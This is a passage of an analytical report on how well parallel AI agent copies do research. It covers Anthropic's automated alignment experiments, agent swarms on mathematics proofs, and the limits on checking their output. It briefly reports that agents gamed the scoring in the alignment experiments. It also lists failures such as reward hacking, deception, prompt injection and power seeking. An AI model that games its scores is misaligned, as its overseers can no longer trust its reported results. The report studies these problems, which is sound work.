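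Teams can also stall because they remember too much. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with four parallel agents that each had a quarter as much money to spend. Each arrangement ran three times on four tasks, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a programming-contest problem, the four agents scored 21% higher on average than the single agent. On the language-model training task that Gao and colleagues used, the four agents did no better than the single agent.

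Much of the 21% average gain from using four agents instead of one seems to come from avoiding bad runs. The best run with four agents was only 5% better than the best run with one, and the single agent's results varied nearly four times as much.

All the arrangements slowed down as the agents accumulated notes and failed attempts. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated chip, agents working alone ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, and in 531 of those they declared that no further progress was possible. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles, but a team later got the program down to 1,077.

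Tan and colleagues reset that team three times in each run. Each time, they deleted every agent's notes and conversation, kept only the best solution, and started four new agents from it. The new agents could see one another's solutions. The team beat the single agent on all four tasks, by 39% on the contest problem and by 2% on language-model training.

In a further test on the contest problem, each agent in a stalled team got 30 more proposals. Teams that kept their history improved by 1.4%, while teams that started afresh improved by 9.2% for about 60% of the cost. In their first few attempts, the fresh agents typically changed 40 lines of the program at a time, compared with 6 for agents that kept their history. There were only three runs of each kind, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

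These results reverse part of Brooks's law. Human newcomers slow a late project because they don't know its history, but in these experiments new copies were useful because they didn't know it. This makes a shared record hard to design, since copies repeat each other's experiments without one but stop trying bold ideas if they see too much of it.

### From fourteen agents to a million

The largest team in these five studies had fourteen agents, and a million is about 70,000 times as many. Results from small teams are compatible with very different outcomes for a million agents, as the AIRA2 data illustrate. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted the results for one, two, four and eight agents with a formula in which the benefit of extra agents grows with the logarithm of their number. For a 72-hour run, the formula gives the 74th percentile for four agents, the 78th for eight and the 94th for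 a million. If instead only four agents can work usefully on a problem at once, as in Trammell's model with a low limit, a million agents would do no better than four, at about the 76th percentile. Both accounts fit the measured scores for four and eight agents within the margin of error.

The formula also assumes that enough agents would eventually reach the 100th percentile, so it can't reveal a ceiling below that. The decline at fourteen agents in AutoScientists may be a fault of that particular system that better parallelization could correct, so it doesn't show that larger teams must fail. Crowding was also a problem in an experiment with 936 agents.

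A developer with a million copies would probably divide them among many problems. It could form 100,000 teams of ten, each about the size of the teams in these experiments. The experiments would then give some evidence of how well each team works, but the total output would depend on whether there are 100,000 useful questions to give them and whether anyone can combine the answers. Red-teaming might supply that many questions, but a theory that still lacks a precise question could not.

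Nearly all the experiments on sharing and team size also had an automatic score, which the agents could use to see when an idea was wrong. This protects a team from shared mistakes, because a bad solution gets a low score even if every agent believes in it. Much alignment research has no such score. If copies of a model share a mistaken view of what makes an AI system safe, every team will have that view, even if the copies are divided into 100,000 teams.

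## What happened when parallel copies did alignment research?

In 2026 Anthropic twice gave teams of Claude copies an alignment problem that could be scored automatically. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first experiment, which used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported the second, which used teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and was mentioned earlier under the report's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Both experiments compared the copies with human researchers, so we can try to estimate how many researchers the copies were worth.

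### A weak model teaching a strong one

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, and some of their feedback will be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weak model, which makes some mistakes. They hope the strong model will use what it already knows to do better than the weak one, instead of copying its mistakes.

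Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score, called performance gap recovered or PGR, is

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. If it instead trains on the teacher's labels and reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

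Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one reached 0.23. The nine copies received the code for those methods as a starting point. Each copy had its own workspace, and they all shared a forum, a store of code and a server that would score an unlimited number of attempts. The copies chose what to try, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, including model training, or $22 per copy-hour.

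The 0.97 is probably a little too high, because the copies could keep trying variations until one happened to do well on the test examples. The agents also sometimes gamed the scoring in both of Anthropic's experiments, and the researchers disqualified the cases they caught.

The copies found several quite different methods that beat the human baseline. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another mainly kept the examples where the teacher's label fitted patterns in the student's internal representation of the text, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here,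 since each training run took less than two hours and the score showed at once whether an idea had worked. This approach would be much less practical if each attempt took a month.

### Giving each copy a different direction

Each copy started with its own vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine copies without suggestions. That team improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the human baseline, which is a little below 0.69.

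To measure the variety of ideas, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. At each step of the experiment they then calculated the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of copies working on family i. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of families. If nine copies work on nine different families, H is 3.17 bits and the effective number is nine. If six copies work on self-training and the other three each work on something else, H is 1.45 bits and the effective number is 2.7. If all nine work on self-training, H is zero.

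Entropy fell quickly in the team without suggestions, as its copies concentrated on a few families, while the other team stayed varied. The measure is coarse, because two copies can test very different ideas within one family. But *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) grouped proposals by their text and reports a similar result, with ten parallel agents given identical prompts concentrating on fewer ideas.

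The difference in final scores is less certain, because it comes from one team of each kind. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often get stuck at substantially different scores, and that the gaps remain even after much more computation. Some of the difference between the two teams could therefore be luck.

More detailed guidance made results worse. In trial runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and copies wasted time on plans they would otherwise have dropped after an early bad result. A fixed workflow also hurt, because copies could no longer run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment.

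Wen and colleagues also tried three ways of sharing findings. Copies could search a database by keyword, send questions to a remote search tool, or browse a full set of the findings in their own workspace. The full set worked best, because copies came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for. Giving every copy the full set is easy with nine copies but wouldn't work with a million. The results on guidance and sharing come from development runs, and the team didn't confirm them at full scale.

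### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the copies had found for chat replies and tried them on mathematics and code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the copies' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. According to the full report, however, it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then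 combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences to work out which labels are probably correct. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't elicit the preferences well enough, because they only asked the model to answer A or B without reasoning first.

The production test shows that a method that scores high on a small problem can be of very little use elsewhere. It doesn't show that the copies' best method, which scored 0.97, fails on large models, because nobody reported trying it there. A headcount based on the 0.97 score would include work that may be useful only for one pair of small models.

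### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues asked copies to correct faults in small open-weight models. Each team of five copies worked on one fault. Four other agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. The five copies then repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours: read the survey and a shared leaderboard, propose a training method, write a short paper describing it, get an automated reviewer's approval for the code, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and post the score. They could not train the model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

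A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. If a model answers honestly 60% of the time, a method that raises this to 90% closes 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test it didn't improve.

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model used to check it |
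|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success) | 44 | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 4.7 times |
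| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | 2 times |

These methods transferred better than the one in the April production test. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a test the copies had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that uses one AI model to create situations that might lead another to misbehave. Using several tests seems to have been important. When a team had only one prompt-injection test to optimise, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 12%.

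Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. All ten reported methods made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, though each drop was within the margin of error.

The copies mostly refined published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The lack of variety didn't clearly hurt the results, because the copies could still improve the details. On two of the failures, they also switched to another technique when it began to score higher.

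Starting with more varied ideas also didn't help. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five copies shared one human idea, and teams whose copies each started from a different human idea. They ran each kind of team seven times. Five different ideas gave an initial entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 bits for one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, every kind of team fell to about 0.4 bits, or an effective 1.3 families, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

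This appears to conflict with the April result, where assigning different directions helped a great deal. Published research already pointed to workable fixes for jailbreaks, so the copies lost little by converging. For weak-to-strong supervision, the best earlier methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The August comparison also used seven runs of each kind, while April's used one. Assigning directions may therefore be most useful when nobody yet knows what works, which is also when a developer would most want to add copies.

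### Researchers with eight hours and one attempt

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to compete with the copies. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Anthropic's team carried out and scored the ideas, but the researchers couldn't see the results and try again.

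The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the copies took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On three failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the copies took an average of 8.6 hours.

The comparison favours the copies in several ways. Their result is the best of about 150 noisy attempts, whereas people submitted about four ideas per failure. The copies took 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, and at a rate of 150 attempts in 48 hours, they would have tried about 20 methods by then. On deception, the copies' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. But Anthropic also reports that the copies' best method did only 20% better than the best human one, and both relied mainly on training the model to give the same honest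 answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

*takes on automating alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to the April result, arguing that people might have beaten the copies with the same number of experiments. That may well be true, but running many experiments is part of what a developer gets from automated researchers. The objection matters more for the exchange rate, because these comparisons don't separate the quality of a copy's ideas from the number of attempts it gets.

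Chen and colleagues also gave 30 teams a human idea to develop and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. At least for problems like these, copies don't seem to need an experienced person to choose their direction.

### What longer searches added

On average, the August teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of their run. In two further experiments, each lasting a week, twelve copies trained larger models to avoid ten failures at once. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 11 out of 100 after two hours, 17 after a day and 22 by the end of the week. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the best score reached 39 by the third day, and 112 more attempts over the last 80 hours did not improve it. If all twelve copies kept running, they used 960 copy-hours in those 80 hours, more than the whole April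 experiment.

Higher test scores also didn't always mean a safer model. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different parts of the leaderboard and ran the Petri audit, which rates misbehaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the work that moved a method from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore seems to have made little difference to its audit score. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, so they could have missed smaller gains.

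### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The August report also describes an early trial of one generation of AI helping to align the next. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

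In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering ten failures, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while Tülu 3, a published training procedure for open-weight models, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

This is the closest either experiment came to real alignment work on a leading model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising to reduce the same ten failures that the audit measured, while Anthropic has to address many others in its own training. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

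### How many researchers were the copies worth?

The April experiment gives three different answers. Assume that the two researchers worked eight hours a day, for a total of 112 hours.

- **By hours.** The copies worked for 800 hours. It would take 20 people to work that long in five eight-hour days.
- **By cost.** Anthropic paid the researchers in the August experiment $150 an hour. At that rate, $18,000 buys 120 hours, or three people for five days.
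- **By result.** The copies' score was 4.2 times the human one. If the score rose in proportion to labour, people would need about 470 hours to reach 0.97, which is 12 people for five days. If it rose with the square root of labour, they would need about 2,000 hours, or 50 people. If tuning older methods could never get past 0.5, no number of people doing that would be enough.

In a similar calculation for August, the 30 human ideas took up to 240 hours in total, or about 34 hours for each of the seven failures. Five copies surpassed the best of these ideas in 6.4 hours, which is 32 copy-hours. One copy-hour was therefore equivalent to roughly one researcher-hour, and five copies running day and night did the work of 16 people on eight-hour days. Using the 8.6-hour average from the four failures with a successful human idea lowers the estimate to 12 people. Each copy cost about $4 an hour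 to run, so all five cost $480 a day, enough to hire one researcher for just over three hours.

| Basis | April: nine copies | August: five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 20 researchers | 15 researchers |
| What the same money would hire | 3 researchers | 0.4 researchers |
| Result | 12 to 50 researchers, or no limit | 12 to 16 researchers |

The three methods disagree because they measure different things, as they did for the software task earlier. Counting hours ignores how much a copy gets done in an hour. Counting cost makes a team of copies equal to fewer researchers as it gets cheaper, even if it does the same work. The two cost figures also aren't fully comparable, since the April one includes the cost of training models and the August one doesn't. Counting results depends on how much better people would have done with more time, which neither experiment tested.

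The people and the copies also had different jobs. In April the people tuned existing methods while the copies could invent new ones, and in August the people couldn't run any experiments. If we simply scaled up the April figures, which all come from the same five days of work, a million copies would equal about 330,000 researchers by cost, 2.2 million by hours and up to 5.5 million by result.

### Could thousands of copies turn months into hours?

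Wen and colleagues write that thousands of copies could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Two thousand copies could do 800 hours of work in 24 minutes. But a single training run in their experiment could take nearly two hours, and copies often needed the result of one experiment to choose the next. Ten such runs in sequence would take most of a day, regardless of the number of copies.

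The time saved is also hard to interpret. The copies took five days and the people took seven, but the people never reached 0.97, so we don't know how many months that would have taken them. The evidence fits the claim best for problems like those in August, where each run lasted half an hour and the copies beat the human ideas within a working day.

Neither experiment varied the number of copies on the same problem, so they give no estimate of the parallel exponent. Nine copies could each take a different direction, but if a thousand copies were spread evenly over Wen and colleagues' eleven families, about 90 would work on each. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports tests with up to about 100 agents on other tasks. Twenty independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Agents in teams kept improving for longer, and several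 separate teams did better than a single team of 100.

Thousands of copies would need a lot of hardware for their experiments too. Gao and colleagues recommend using no more experimenting agents than the available hardware can keep busy. In the week-long August runs, each copy had eight H100 chips for its experiments, so a thousand copies would need 8,000, plus the chips that run the copies. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. Each attempt to correct one could then take days to test, compared with half an hour of training in their main experiment.

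Anthropic deliberately chose a problem for the April experiment that was unusually well suited to automation, and Wen and colleagues expect that designing good scores will become the main difficulty. Neither team of copies had to decide what a safe model is or judge an argument that no test could settle. Bowkis and colleagues warn that on such questions, a developer that misjudges how much its copies' errors overlap could be badly wrong about a model's safety even if no individual finding is badly wrong.

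## What have hundreds or thousands of agents produced together?

No team in Anthropic's alignment experiments had more than twelve copies. In 2026, several organisations used much larger groups of agents for mathematics and machine-learning research. Some of the mathematics groups settled decades-old open questions within days. In machine learning, 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing studies that were careful but contained few new ideas.

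### Rival attempts at one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether smooth motion in these equations can end in a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof within 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

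OpenAI first launched several groups of agents whose members could message each other. The problem has four official versions, and OpenAI gave different versions to different groups, so some looked for a proof that the motion stays smooth while others looked for a breakdown. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) in about 50 hours.

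OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the solution to the easier problem. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received findings this way. During the run, OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

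If the 100 agents on the easier problem started at the same time as the rest, they finished more than halfway through the 88 hours. The run therefore had a serial step that a small group completed. OpenAI doesn't say how long the proof would have taken with 1,000 agents instead of 10,000, so we can't tell how much the other 9,000 added.

A much smaller group made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros carry detailed information about the prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

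Claude worked in two sessions. In the first, about 1,000 short-lived agents generated and tested 650 ideas, and none of them worked. The second session began about ten days later. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, describes this second session. One coordinating copy launched 60 others over a little more than two days. Each worked alone and saw only a written brief and the files the brief told it to read. Thirty worked on the hypothesis, but their attempts failed or went unused. Another 13 checked other agents' work, and only two supplied the core ideas. The rest produced supporting material or side results, searched the literature, or wrote the paper.

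Most of these agents pursued rival ideas, but the successful argument was a chain:

1. One agent tried to construct an object that would have proved the whole hypothesis. It failed because a certain mathematical form had negative directions where it needed only positive ones.
2. Twelve hours later, the coordinator realised that negative directions might be a way to count zeros that are off the line, and asked another agent to try it.
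3. That agent found no negative directions to count, so it counted positive ones instead. Each zero on the line supplies at most one positive direction, and so does each pair of zeros off the line. If there are N zeros and P positive directions, at least 2P − N zeros must therefore be on the line. The agent showed that P is at least three-quarters of N, which puts at least half of the zeros on the line.
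4. A third agent found a sharper inequality that raised the share to two-thirds. A better choice of test functions then gave 67.2%.

More copies couldn't have run these steps in parallel, because each step's brief depended on what an earlier agent had found.

The first session had far more agents than the second, but the final argument used none of the first session's ideas. The coordinator treated them mainly as a list of things not to repeat. Fewer agents working for longer succeeded where many short attempts had failed. The comparison isn't controlled, because the second session had that list from the start, and we can't rule out from the logs that something on it prompted the idea in step 2.

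The two results also help check the rates used to convert tokens into researcher time. Claude wrote 31 million tokens across both sessions, while OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. At Finnveden's rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second, the zeta result is equivalent to 11 eight-hour days of one person's work, and the Navier–Stokes proof to 180 years. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the previous zeta record had stood since 2020, so few people would expect a mathematician to match the new result in 11 days. Finnveden's rate therefore seems to greatly undervalue the copies on this problem.

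But a rate based only on famous successes would overvalue the agents. OpenAI's agents also wrote 170 billion tokens on other problems. OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems, though it had taken agents off them partway through. Executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

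### Parts of one proof, and thousands of separate problems

Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents divided up the work of writing the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and finished in 11 days. The theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written the whole proof in Lean, and people expected that to take years. The agents proved 30,300 smaller theorems and used about 29,500 of them.

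The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Each unit of work is one theorem statement, and the platform records which theorems depend on which. Because the statements are exact and Lean checks the proofs, an agent can use another agent's theorem without reading the proof. This avoids much of the communication that usually slows down large teams. People had already found the proof, so the agents also had a rough outline to follow.

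OpenAI took the opposite approach in October 2026, when it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 separate problems. It posted 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If every problem took three hours, running one ChatGPT Pro session at a time would take 500 days, while running 4,000 at once would take three hours. For work like this, output grows almost in proportion to the number of copies until the problems run out.

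Copies may not be able to supply their own problems. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models generated 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 5%, or about 200, were not duplicates. OpenAI avoided duplicates by giving its model 4,000 distinct questions.

The most famous result of the year is weak evidence about large groups, because accounts of it don't give the number of agents. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power it took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You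 couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. Also on 20 November, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, but they haven't said how many copies they used, so we can't tell whether a problem like that needs thousands.

### Machine-learning research by 936 agents

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, an experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks. The agents had no single problem to solve. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. They published the studies on a shared server and discussed them in chat rooms.

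The agents were good at careful work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that agents recalculated one another's main findings from saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Two Gemini models also compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months, without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.0 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty.

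The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. In this experiment, one laboratory's way of working seems to have mattered more than the number of agents.

The novelty gap looked much wider in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing what it already knows. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on this subject with 166 human papers:

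| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves, without going on to fix it. Part of the gap comes from the choice of human papers, all of which major conferences had accepted. Reviewers at these conferences look for new methods, so they had already rejected much of the less original human work. The agents also earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which gave them less reason to keep looking for a fix. The gap was small in the comparison with preprints, which suggests that 20% against 90% overstates the difference between the agents and ordinary human researchers. But the agents clearly did not produce many new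 methods, despite their large numbers.

The agents also built little on one another's work. Their citation chains, in which one study leads to a second and the second to a third, were no deeper than random citation would produce. On average, each agent sent about ten chat messages in twelve weeks, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent about 270 each in less than four days. The 936 agents could also read one another's papers, so the message counts understate their contact, but most of their studies were still separate pieces of work.

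More contact between agents doesn't necessarily help. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring, much like the smaller teams that converged on the first good solution they saw.

Asaria and colleagues tried to organise a large group so that this would happen less. Their system, Research City, has a few hundred lead agents, called principal investigators, that write proposals and compete for computing power. Each winner directs about 100 other agents. The lead agents present their results at occasional conferences, so that groups can test different approaches before seeing which one is ahead.

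Asaria and colleagues describe Research City as a society of ten thousand researchers. That figure includes every agent that has ever done research in the system, whereas OpenAI's 10,000 agents all ran at the same time. The two headcounts therefore represent very different amounts of labour.

A human asked the society to improve the pretraining of language models, the first and longest stage of training. The society's most promising result came from growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computation than training from scratch. It ran each method three times, and the difference was far larger than the variation between runs. Other laboratories tested whether the method is still more efficient when the computation used to train the small model is included, and they didn't all agree. No outsiders have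 reviewed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared their system with an unorganised group that has the same computing power.

### Why the results differ

| Group | How the agents split the work | How anyone could tell they had succeeded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, about 10,000 agents | Rival approaches, with findings pooled later | Lean | Solved in 88 hours |
| Zeta zeros, about 60 agents | Rival ideas, linked by a coordinator | Agent referees, then mathematicians and Lean | 41.6% raised to 67.2% |
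| Fermat's Last Theorem, dozens of agents | Parts of one proof | Lean | Written in Lean in 11 days |
| About 4,000 problems | Separate problems | Proofs that others can check | 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results |
| *A Society of AI Scientists*, 936 agents | Mostly separate studies | Rerunning code, which confirms numbers but not their importance | Careful studies, few new methods |
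| Research City, about 10,000 agents over time | Competing proposals | Repeat experiments | A possible 30% saving, still in dispute |

With a proof checker, rival attempts are worthwhile even if only one agent out of 10,000 finds a correct proof, because the checker rejects the wrong ones. In machine learning, rerunning the code shows whether a number is right, but somebody still has to interpret it. The 936 agents were much weaker at this. Of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% took this as proof of no effect, when the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Research City's disagreement over the 30% saving has no equivalent in mathematics, because two laboratories with valid Lean proofs can't reach opposite conclusions about the same statement.

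Agents working on mathematics also waited for little besides their own reasoning and some quick calculations. In most of the machine-learning studies, agents trained or probed models, so they needed hardware for experiments as well as for reasoning, and had to wait for the results.

The need for new concepts is harder to judge. The zeta argument combined two existing lines of research in a way that nobody had tried, and Wiles had already supplied the concepts for Fermat's Last Theorem. Researchers in continual learning, however, often have to invent the method or the benchmark. These examples don't show that AI can't invent concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

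The models differed too. The Navier–Stokes, zeta and 4,000-problem results all came from unreleased models, and OpenAI describes the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The 936 agents ran on a mixture of models, about two-thirds of them versions of Claude. If the same 35 laboratories repeated their experiment with the models used for the mathematics, the share of studies with new ideas might rise considerably. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and later models have often overcome such limitations within months.

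Both projects that tried rival ideas in mathematics kept their agents apart at first. OpenAI pooled findings only after its groups of agents had worked separately, and Claude's coordinator decided which earlier reports each new agent would read. This probably kept the agents from all pursuing whichever idea looked best early on. But nobody has given the same problem to two groups of this size with the same model and different rules for sharing, so the available evidence can't separate the effect of organisation from the effects of better models and easier checking.

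### Which alignment problems resemble which?

Some alignment theory could become as easy to divide among agents as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. ARC's work on calculating a network's average output already has fairly precise goals, and if researchers can write those goals as theorem statements, thousands of copies could work on them. The hard part would then be choosing the statements, because a Lean proof that a model meets some definition of safe behaviour is only as useful as the definition.

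Red-teaming is more like OpenAI's 4,000 problems, because copies can work separately and a successful attack is usually easy to recognise. But if every attack fails, the developer has no proof that the model is safe, just as the problems OpenAI's model failed to solve may still have solutions.

Scored experiments on training methods, like the one with nine Claude copies, have features of both fields. They have an automatic score, as in mathematics, but the copies have to wait for training runs. Unlike a theorem, which remains true, a training method that made one model honest may not work on the next, more powerful model.

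Research into why a model misbehaves is closer to what the 936 agents did. Copies can measure the behaviour and check one another's numbers, but explaining it takes judgement, which was the agents' weakest point. Conceptual alignment research is harder still, because there may be no code to rerun and there is no equivalent of Lean to check which argument is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI. Developers can test a new model's capabilities much more easily than its safety. If Yudkowsky is right, adding AI copies to both capabilities and alignment research could speed up capabilities more.

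## Can results be checked as fast as copies produce them?

Suppose a developer's copies produce 1,000 candidate results a week, and its staff can check 20. If the developer relies only on checked results, its usable progress depends on whichever is smaller, production or checking capacity:

results checked per week = the smaller of (results produced, results people can check)

| Results produced per week | Results checked per week | Unchecked after a year | Time to clear the backlog |
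|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | None |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50,960 | 49 years |
| 10,000 | 20 | 518,960 | 499 years |

If each copy produces one result a week and the reviewers can check 20, then 20 copies keep the reviewers fully occupied and another 980 only add to the backlog. A second review team of the same size would double the number of checked results.

Copies can help, however, by screening results before reviewers check them. Suppose that 10% of the 1,000 results are correct and important. Reviewers who check 20 a week at random will find about two of these. If an AI screener passes 90% of the good results and 10% of the rest, 90 good and 90 bad results remain, and reviewers who choose from those will find about ten good ones a week. With 10,000 results of the same quality, they would still find only about ten, because they can check only 20 a week.

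### Weeks of output, months of review

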